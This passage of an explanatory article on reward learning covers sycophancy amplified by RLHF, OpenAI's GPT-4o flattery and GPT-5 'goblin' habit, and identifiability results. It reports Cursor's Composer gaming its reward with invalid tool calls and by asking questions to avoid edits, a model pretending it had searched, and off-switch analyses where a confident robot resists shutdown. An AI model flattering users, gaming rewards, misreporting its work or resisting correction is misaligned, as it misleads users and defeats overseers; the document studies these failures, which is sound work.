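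Training can also turn a small bias in the ratings into a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the penalised training described earlier, which reweights responses by exp(r/τ). Here r is the learned reward and τ is the penalty weight, so a smaller τ lets the reward change the model more. They prove that training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief on a given prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/τ) is higher for responses that agree than for those that don't.

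Suppose 20% of the original model's responses agree with the user's mistake, and the learned reward scores each of them 0.5 above the rest. Training raises their share to 29% when τ is 1, 65% when τ is 0.25, and 97% when τ is 0.1. A million more ratings of the same kind would not change the 0.5 difference.

A reward can be higher on average for corrections and still make agreement more common. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing responses get 0 and the other 1% get 6. With lighter training, at τ = 2, the average of exp(r/τ) is 1.65 for corrections and 1.19 for agreement, so agreement becomes rarer. At τ = 1, the averages are 2.72 and 5.02, so agreement becomes more common. A developer who tested only the model trained at τ = 2 would see an improvement. In experiments on several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement,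 and that this changed behaviour in every set-up they tried.

Independent evidence suggests that people rate flattery too highly. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in *Science* with 11 models and 2,405 participants. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who received validating advice became surer that they were right and less willing to repair their conflicts, but they preferred and trusted the validating assistant more. These findings come from experiments rather than ChatGPT ratings, and OpenAI hasn't published how strongly its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data favour agreement. It says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

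### How much of the GPT-4o failure was ambiguity?

If OpenAI's account is right, the main problem was a biased source. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data apparently favored flattery over frankness, rather than leaving the choice between them ambiguous.

There was probably some ambiguity too. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at the time. If two reward functions differ only in how they value the answer's effect on that person a month later, immediate ratings will fit both equally well, no matter how many are collected.

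The tests had more of a coverage problem than the ratings, which came from real conversations. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. But the lack of a sycophancy test was an ordinary oversight, because OpenAI had already discussed the risk and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. A dedicated test might have stopped the launch without any advance in reward learning.

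The role of the thumbs signal is less certain than the sequence of events. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says each change "may have played a part". A direct test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappears, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

### Goblins in GPT-5

A later fault in OpenAI's models was easy to miss because it was mostly harmless. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the GPT-5 series of models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

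After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither word was common enough to seem alarming.

Mentions of the creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. The instructions for this personality were to use playful language, which explained some of the difference.

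OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions rose during training in responses with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without them, though from a much lower starting point. The same network produces both kinds of response, so making a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the other unless something else in training discourages it.

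The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. If the outputs mention goblins, the model trained on them becomes more likely to write about goblins, and its own outputs can then enter the next dataset. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Reusing outputs this way adds examples to a dataset but no independent evidence of what people want.

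OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5. That model launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

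The reward for the Nerdy personality was biased because it gave extra credit for creature metaphors, which nobody had meant to reward. Training on more outputs scored the same way would have reinforced the habit. The reward also left it ambiguous where the style belonged, since within the Nerdy condition, a model that uses creature metaphors only when asked to be nerdy earns the same reward as one that uses them everywhere. Further Nerdy training can't distinguish the two, but scoring ordinary conversations for unwanted creature metaphors could.

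The habit survived partly because no evaluation tested for it. One mention of a goblin is harmless, so the habit didn't cause a sudden drop in any evaluation score, and developers can't write a test for every word a model might overuse. This was a smaller testing oversight than the one with GPT-4o. OpenAI measured the increase in November and could have looked for the cause before GPT-5.5 began training, but it had little reason to treat a rare and harmless word as urgent.

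The evidence about the cause is better than for GPT-4o, because OpenAI compared scores for outputs on the same task. But outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and may have scored higher partly for that reason. The parallel rise in the two conditions could also have a common cause elsewhere in training. OpenAI writes that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, and it doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward for comparison.

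### A coding model trained on its users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described two faults in its coding model, Composer, and traced both to how Cursor calculated rewards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. It can release a new version every five hours. With this training, A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

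The first fault came from a filter Cursor used to discard training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. An attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. An invalid tool call avoids this penalty because the filter removes the example before training. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

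Cursor had created this gap in coverage itself. A million more sessions would have contained many more broken calls, and the filter would have removed those too. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as failures.

The second fault was in the reward function. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid being penalised for a bad edit by not writing the code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward did not discourage asking too many. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward. The reward formula itself favoured the wrong behaviour, so ambiguity had little to do with this fault, and more data scored in the same way would have continued to favour that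 behaviour.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes such faults harder to hide, because users who are trying to get work done will complain about them. This is plausible for a coding assistant that won't edit code, but less convincing for flattery, because the users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the model that flattered them.

Monitoring also depends on someone noticing the unwanted behaviour. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's engineers watch for unexpected behaviour during training and sometimes add rewards to correct it. For instance, they saw the model leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times use only the terminal. The report doesn't trace either behaviour to a particular reward.

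### Would tests on real conversations have caught these faults?

OpenAI has since studied a way to make its tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next response. They then search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of known kinds.

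They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. The method would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. But it underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do this, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the actual figure was 35.2.

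A replay like this might well have exposed the goblins, because a sudden rise in a word's frequency is easy to measure once someone looks for it. Catching GPT-4o's flattery would have required a judge that penalised flattery. A judge trained on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have scored the flattering responses as an improvement.

Users' reactions after release can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to work out what had gone wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's guidelines. In one, the assistant kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. The method is less suited to detecting flattery, which can leave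 users feeling better about a bad decision.

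## Which other kinds of data would narrow the possibilities?

OpenAI and Cursor corrected their models by changing what they rewarded or measured. Resolving ambiguity about the reward also requires different data. A log of a demonstrator walking between the two rooms can't be used to tell whether leaving room A earns −0.69 or 9.31, however long the log is. About ten observations made after the door jams are enough to distinguish the two.

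### The same demonstrator in a second environment

In room A, a demonstrator with the flat reward tries the jammed door half the time, while one with the 9.31 reward tries it 99.99% of the time. The chance that a demonstrator with the flat reward tries the door on all ten of ten visits is about one in a thousand.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for noisily rational demonstrators. The log from one environment gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value for each state. A log from a second environment gives another formula, with its own unknown values. If the reward is the same in both environments, the formulas must agree for every action in every state:

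λ ln π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ ln π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations in 2n unknowns. The hospital example, with 500 locations and four moves at each, gives 2,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee that the reward can be recovered, because some equations may only repeat what others already imply. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer moves the unknowns to one side, writes their coefficients as a matrix and finds its rank, which is the number of independent rows. The reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The test uses only the transitions and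 discount factors, so an engineer who knows these can run it before collecting any demonstrations.

Here is the matrix for the two rooms, with γ at 0.9. The door works in environment 1 and is jammed in environment 2.

| Action | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Try to switch from A | 1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
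| Try to switch from B | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Subtracting the "stay in A" row from the "switch from A" row gives (0.9, −0.9, 0, 0). The same subtraction for room B gives its negative, (−0.9, 0.9, 0, 0). One of the four rows is therefore redundant, and the rank is 3, which is the 2 × 2 − 1 that the test requires. If the door works in both environments, the rank is only 2, however long the logs are.

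The observer can use the redundant equation to check the assumptions. Because the log from the working door is split evenly, any reward that makes the demonstrator try the jammed door more often in room A must make them try it less often in room B. If the demonstrator tries the jammed door 90% of the time in both rooms, no reward fits, so the observer knows that an assumption is wrong.

The environments don't have to differ much. Rolland and colleagues simulated two versions of a grid of 100 squares. A random step replaced the chosen move 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other, and that difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

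However, small differences take more data to exploit. If the door jams on one attempt in ten, a demonstrator with the 9.31 reward tries it on 52.5% of visits to room A instead of 50%. Telling those two rates apart takes about 1,600 visits. If the door jams on one attempt in a hundred, it takes about 200,000 visits.

### Different odds and different horizons

A change in the odds can also serve as a second environment. When a trolley blocked the corridor one time in ten, the porters' log gave only one equation, 0.9x + 0.1y = 8, where x is the reward for a clear last move and y is the reward for a blocked one. Suppose the hospital keeps a second log during a busy month, when the corridor is blocked three times in ten. Porters with rewards of 9 and −1 would then take the corridor on about 73% of trips, and porters with rewards of 10 and −10 on about 19%. The new log gives a value for 0.7x +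 0.3y, and the two equations determine x and y.

In this example, the reward depends on where an action leads, but the theorems of Cao et al. and Rolland et al. assume that it depends only on the state and the action. Without that assumption, pushing a jammed door and walking through a working one could have different rewards, and watching someone at the jammed door would reveal only the reward for pushing it.

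Two people in the same environment can also provide the missing equations if they have the same reward but different discount factors. Suppose a second demonstrator walks between the rooms with the door working and γ at 0.5. This person leaves room A half the time with the flat reward, but 98% of the time with the 9.31 reward because the low value of room B matters less at this discount factor.

Observers rarely know people's discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that a wrong guess can lead to a unique but incorrect reward. In the two-room example, suppose the observer sees the 98% but assumes that the second demonstrator's γ is 0.7 instead of 0.5. A reward still fits both logs perfectly, but it makes leaving A better than staying by 18 instead of 9. If the observer assumes 0.95, the fitted reward makes leaving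 worse than staying by 72.

Yao and colleagues found a unique reward for every pair of discount factors they tried in one of their simulated tasks. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors fitted in all three tasks they tested. But in the two rooms, the ambiguity remains because a third demonstrator adds one more unknown discount factor along with one more observation.

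### What a second environment can't settle

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward up to a constant if the environment contains a variable whose changes depend only on its own previous value. For example, suppose a hospital ventilation unit starts and stops by itself and can be heard everywhere in the building. The porters may hate the noise, but nothing they do affects it, so it has no influence on their routes. Their demonstrations therefore wouldn't show whether a robot that could switch the unit off should do so.

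This doesn't matter if the robot can't affect the noise either. Rolland and colleagues tested a similar case on a grid where wind pushed the agent around. Demonstrators under four wind patterns revealed as much about the reward as any larger number did. The reward remained ambiguous, but it still led to the best policy under a new wind pattern. They prove more generally that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to a new environment if and only if demonstrations there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

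The rank test is also unreliable when engineers have to estimate the transitions. Two sets of measurements from the same building will differ slightly, which can make one environment look like two. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. The conclusion holds if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is greater than ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε is the largest possible error in the estimated transition matrices. This singular value measures how close the matrix is to losing another independent row. For the two rooms, ε has to be below about 0.05.

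The behavioural model still has to be right. Someone who gets 9.31 for leaving A but doesn't know that the door is jammed will try it half the time, and the observer will wrongly conclude that the reward is flat. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, describes a person who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. An algorithm that assumes they know about it may infer that something on the long route is rewarding. If the observer knows nothing about how people plan, a planner that ignores the reward will fit the behaviour no matter how many environments the data covers.

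### Restricting the reward to chosen features

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of its choices. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799, but two environments gave only 552. When the researchers restricted the reward to three features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same two environments determined it exactly.

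The restriction can also rule out the intended reward. In the hospital with carpet only where patients sleep, if the engineer lists carpet as a feature but forgets sleeping patients, the log yields a unique answer, a penalty of 4 for carpet. Logging more trips makes that estimate more precise, but the robot will still avoid carpet in an empty office and roll past sleeping patients in a room without carpet.

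A second environment also helps here. If porters in another hospital walk freely over carpet in empty offices, no single carpet penalty fits both logs. The engineer then knows that something is missing, but not what it is.

*Data for IRL* describes a standard maximum-entropy method that failed because of a missing feature. An agent had to fetch a key from one corner before it could open a chest in another, but the data didn't record whether it had the key. The method inferred some reward along the path. A related method performed much better in this case, although it doesn't solve the general problem.

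### Letting the learner choose

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider an agent that chooses the tasks, unlike the observer discussed so far, who had to take whatever environments were available. Each task comes with a known reward, and the person acts on the sum of that reward and their own fixed but unknown one. They show that an agent free to choose any task can identify the person's reward.

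Known bonuses can be used to measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Suppose a porter always takes the route with the higher return, and chooses the corridor over the lobby. Even a million logged trips would not show how large the difference in return is. If the hospital pays a bonus for using the lobby, the porter switches when the bonus exceeds the difference. If the difference is between 0 and 20, a bonus of 10 shows which half of that range it lies in, and ten well-chosen bonuses narrow it to a range about 0.02 wide. The method assumes that porters add the bonus to everything else they care about, which real people may not do.

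Villin and colleagues study a learner that can choose only from a fixed set of environments. Their algorithm first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly chooses the one where another demonstration should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They also tested a version that skips the first step. The table gives the largest shortfall in return across 1,000 new environments after 100 simulated demonstrations. In one test, the ten training environments were all about equally different from each other, and in the other, some were much more alike than others.

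| Where the 100 demonstrations came from | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Ten environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Environments chosen from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

When the environments differed evenly, almost all the benefit came from using several, and choosing which ones to use added little. Choosing mattered more when some environments were nearly redundant. In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing the mazes from the start achieved as much with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes that nobody could solve. Because every goal was out of reach, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that no reachable place was better than any other.

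These experiments used small environments, and the algorithm knew the features and how noisy the demonstrator was. Villin and colleagues prove that a wrong assumption about the noise adds an error that depends on how far the demonstrator is from optimal.

Data from the new environment are less useful if they contain no expert demonstrations. Hao and colleagues tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment. Their method uses demonstrations from one version of the simulator and ordinary records from another to estimate the reward and the new policy's values together. With few demonstrations, the squared error in the estimated action values was 3.2, compared with 5.4 for learning the reward first. The policy's shortfall barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.168. The extra records reduced estimation error but not ambiguity, because the researchers had already fixed the reward for giving no treatment.

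### Combining sources and choosing comparisons

Different kinds of data from one environment can also complement each other. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together are less ambiguous than either alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't.

For example, noiseless comparisons of a delivery's three outcomes show only their order. Suppose a perfect porter also gives up a guaranteed middle outcome for a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of the worst. The porter's choice alone doesn't show which outcome is best. Combined with the comparisons, it shows that the middle outcome is less than 30% of the way from the worst to the best. This rules out returns of 2, 1 and 0 for the best, middle and worst outcomes, but still allows 10, 1 and 0.

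Skalse and colleagues add that most data sources seem to be similarly ambiguous within one environment. If an observer already has unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trips, the porters' log from the same building adds nothing. Skalse and colleagues suggest using data from several environments instead.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that first picks environments that rule out different rewards, then picks demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops within them that rule out rewards efficiently. On ten grid layouts not used for teaching, the resulting rewards led to the best behaviour every time. Randomly chosen feedback with the same budget led to worse behaviour.

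In a second set of layouts, which contained lava, random comparisons did worse than emergency stops. Two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons gave no information about it, whereas people stop a robot just before it drives in. The best kind of feedback also depended on how much feedback was available. In one small example, five demonstrations ruled out more reward functions than five comparisons, because each demonstration ranks one route above every other route from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more than demonstrations.

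But the algorithm that chose the feedback had access to the intended reward. The results show how much well-chosen feedback can achieve, but an engineer who doesn't know the reward can't choose feedback this way.

Engineers can look for two rewards that both fit the data, then collect labels on a case where the two rank the answers differently. The medical assistant's dataset, for instance, couldn't distinguish a reward for accuracy from a reward for citing sources. An engineer can write an accurate answer without a source and an inaccurate one with a source, and ask labellers to compare them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers choose the accurate answer 73% of the time if they reward accuracy and 27% if they reward citations. The majority among 20 labels would indicate the right reward about 98% of the time, while 10,000 more comparisons collected the same way as the original data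 would provide no evidence about which reward is right.

It is hard to think of the rival reward functions that new data would need to rule out. Engineers can train several reward models and ask people to compare the responses that the models score most differently, but this won't reveal an error that all the models share, such as scoring a response higher because it contains lists.

### What could a second environment be for a language model?

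The theorems about second environments apply to small worlds with known transitions, so extending them to language models is conjecture. A model that writes a single response has no obvious second environment, because its transitions never change.

More kinds of data are available for models that run commands. Suppose programmers run the tests after every change when the tests take a few seconds. They might value tested code highly or only slightly, since testing takes almost no time. A second log from a project where the tests take an hour would help show how much they value it. Developers could collect such logs deliberately by slowing down some tools or removing others.

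Developers could also change what labellers see. In the software-installation example, comparisons determined only the average of two values, one for successes with errors visible and one for successes with errors hidden. Showing the full commands to some labellers would let developers estimate the two values separately.

Asking people to rate the same answer again later might work like observing them under a second discount factor. A user who likes a flattering answer today may rate it differently a month later, after acting on it. Comparing the two ratings could show how much the later effects matter. But the user may have forgotten the conversation by then, or may blame the answer for bad luck.

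All of these ideas depend on people wanting the same things in both settings. *Data for IRL* recommends collecting data from many contexts, but argues that people's values vary with context and change over time. Its example is that freedom matters when people discuss Covid-19 measures but not when they discuss nuclear disarmament. Developers could fit a separate reward to each context, but then data from one context would no longer narrow the possible rewards in the others.

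## How should a system be trained and used when several rewards still fit?

Developers usually have to release a system while more than one reward still fits their data. The system's behavior then depends on how it handles the remaining rewards, and two sensible rules for doing so can give opposite answers.

Suppose the robot's quickest route into the hospital's new wing crosses a strip of yellow tape, which does not appear in any log or comparison. Under one reward that fits the data, the tape means nothing and this route has a return of 10. Under another, the tape marks a sterile area and the route has a return of −20. A longer route avoids the tape and has a return of 5 under both rewards. The developers think there is a 90% chance that the tape means nothing.

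| What the robot does | Return if the tape means nothing | Return if the area is sterile | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the tape | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| Takes the long route | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks first, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |

If the robot can't ask which reward is intended, it crosses the tape when it plans for the average of the two rewards and takes the long way round when it plans for the worst case. If it can ask, planning for the average leads it to ask, because the answer might change its route. Planning for the worst case still leads it to take the long route without asking, because at worst it loses some reward by asking and goes the long way anyway.

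The 90% matters too, because below about 83%, averaging would also choose the long route instead of the tape. Both rewards fit the data equally well, so the 90% has to come from some other assumption.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the method that kept Alice's robot out of the lava, combines a probability distribution over rewards with worst-case planning. The probabilities come from this assumption about how Alice chose her written function:

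P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × average intended return on the training maps)

The robot then draws a sample of rewards from the resulting distribution and picks the route with the best worst-case score across the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging would ignore the uncertainty, because it leads to the same plan as using the single average reward. If a bonus for lava is as probable as a penalty of the same size, the average is zero and the robot drives straight through the lava.

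"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on maps with 5% lava after training on maps with none. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground, and it still avoided the lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every patch into one of the terrain types seen in training.

Worst-case planning needs a common zero point for the rewards, for the same reason that taking the lower of two reward models' scores does. Adding 30 to both returns in the sterile case would send the robot across the tape. It wouldn't change the choice made by averaging, because both averages would rise by 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points and got the best results by measuring every reward relative to typical behaviour on the training maps. They expect the right choice of zero point to vary with the situation.

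A robot using this method will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold, along with dangerous ones, such as a lava pit. The calculation can find the intended reward only if the designers included it, or something close to it, among the candidates.

### Letting a person supply the missing information

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it as the person acts. Its return depends on the intended reward rather than the person's approval, so within the game it gains nothing by hiding a failed installation. It gains by asking a question whenever the answer is expected to raise its return by more than asking lowers it.

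Solving such games is hard because the machine has to plan over everything it might learn. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one for a building task in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Standard reinforcement learning barely worked because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their algorithm trains a network to predict the house and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search ahead.

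A simulated builder needed 245 actions alone and 179 with this assistant, which placed about a quarter of the house. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that imitated such a helper. When a player removed a block or two from a wall that was too tall, the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks.

The assistant needed a model of how people build, which the researchers made by combining a planner with 18 recorded sessions from five people. The goals also came from a collection of houses, so the assistant started with a good idea of what a house looks like. Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how the approach might work for language models. One model would play a user with a task, and another would judge from the task description whether the assistant had completed it. The judge's scores would be the reward,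 so the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Watching people isn't always enough, even when they act perfectly. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. The first shape needs the next block at the side. The second can take it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability b of 0.2, and the person puts the block at the side. Someone building the second shape would do that half the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability rises to

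2b/(1 + b) = 0.4/1.2 ≈ 0.33

If the person puts a block at the side, the robot still considers the second shape more likely and completes it. A block on top would also lead to the second shape, so the person can't get the first one built. But if people who want the second shape always put the block on top, and the robot expects this, it can infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough in games where every goal can have its own signal. However, a robot that expects signals may misread people who aren't sending any.

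Asking people questions is more direct. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot focus its comparison questions on features whose importance it was unsure of and explain what each question was about. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with people, the choice of questions and the explanations each helped, and combining them helped more. But a robot can only ask about features it can represent, so it will never ask about sleeping patients if nothing in its model corresponds to them.

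### Will an uncertain robot let people switch it off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly would allow the plan only when it is good, so deferring is worth 6. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does best by deferring as long as e is below 0.4.

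More data can remove the robot's incentive to defer. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e. The robot then gains by deferring only if the person's error rate, e, is below 1%.

That is a problem when the confidence is unjustified. In the earlier flattery example, 10,000 biased ratings made a wrong estimate look certain, and a robot that learned from such data would override people when it most needed correcting. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which errors in the assumed set of rewards remove the reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that obey as long as one small, verified component works, even if their probabilities over rewards are wrong.

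Ambiguity doesn't reliably preserve the robot's incentive to wait for a person either. If the robot's model implies that nothing the person does could settle the remaining doubt, waiting has no value, and the robot acts on the average of the rewards that still fit. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person makes mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, but that doesn't make it sufficient. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, with no measure of uncertainty.

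### Limiting how hard the system optimises

Most developers of language models use a simpler safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty limits both the damage from a wrong reward and the improvement from a right one. It works best when large errors in the reward are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely when large errors are more common (heavy-tailed).

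For example, suppose the original model gives a meaningless response once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds 10 to the average learned reward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence rises by only about 0.013, because the policy still responds as before 99.9% of the time. The policy now has a very high learned reward but is no more useful. Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in existing reward models. Their results were consistent with light-tailed errors, which are safer, but they warn that future rewards may differ.

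The penalty can also miss important changes in behaviour. A small change in how often a robot turns left at one junction may send it into a wing that the original policy never visited. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes penalising changes in which situations the system reaches, instead of changes in its action probabilities alone. In its experiments, this could prevent the system from exploiting a wrong reward while still allowing some real improvement.

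No setting of the penalty may be good enough, however. Suppose three policies have these learned rewards and distances from a safe reference policy:

| Policy | Learned reward | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reference | 5 | 0 |
| Best by the intended reward | 7 | 2 |
| Exploits an error | 12 | 3 |

With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the best policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 1 and beats the exploiting one only if λ is above 5, so no λ works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a search for a workable λ in four small grid environments, using a penalty on the situations reached. When the penalty used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, two of the environments had no workable λ in any of ten training runs. In the other two, the share of runs with a workable λ ranged from none to all, depending on how the policies chose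 their actions.

Developers can instead put the caution into the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging and worst-case planning are the two extremes of one formula:

cautious reward = −κ ln E[exp(−r/κ)]

Here E is the average over the rewards that r might take, and a smaller κ means more caution. Crossing the yellow tape scores 6.6 when κ is 100, 5 when κ is about 27, and −17.7 when κ is 1, so the robot switches to the long route when κ falls below about 27. A common shortcut subtracts the variance divided by 2κ from the average. When κ is 1, this gives −33.5, which is worse than the return under either reward. Hahami and colleagues recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because little more than an average and a rough spread can be estimated from a few scores. They stress that any such formula is only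 as reliable as the estimate of uncertainty, and an ensemble whose members share an error will underestimate the uncertainty.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the freedom to choose among rewards that fit the comparisons, so it needs no separate estimate of uncertainty. The method retrains the reward model to lower the scores of the responses it would currently select, relative to those of a reference policy, while still fitting the comparisons. A response keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. When the reward model was used to pick the best of several summaries, retraining raised the share of picks that beat human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained on the new reward also performed well without a penalty for diverging from the original model.

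Too much pessimism rules out good policies along with bad ones. The method's guarantee applies only to policies that the dataset covers. The method also can't correct a preference that the labels consistently support, such as one for flattery, because a reward that scored flattering answers lower would fit the labels worse.

Another approach is to ignore differences in score that probably mean nothing. In an example from *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reward model scored answers to a request for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both are correct, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, which is wrong. Training on such scores teaches a language model the reward model's quirks. The researchers estimated how uncertain each score was, grouped responses with similar scores and gave each group a single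 reward. In tests on mathematics and instruction following, this was never significantly worse than training on the raw scores and often much better. But grouping hides some real differences in quality, and it doesn't remove quirks large enough to put equally good answers in different groups.

### What a pretrained model already knows

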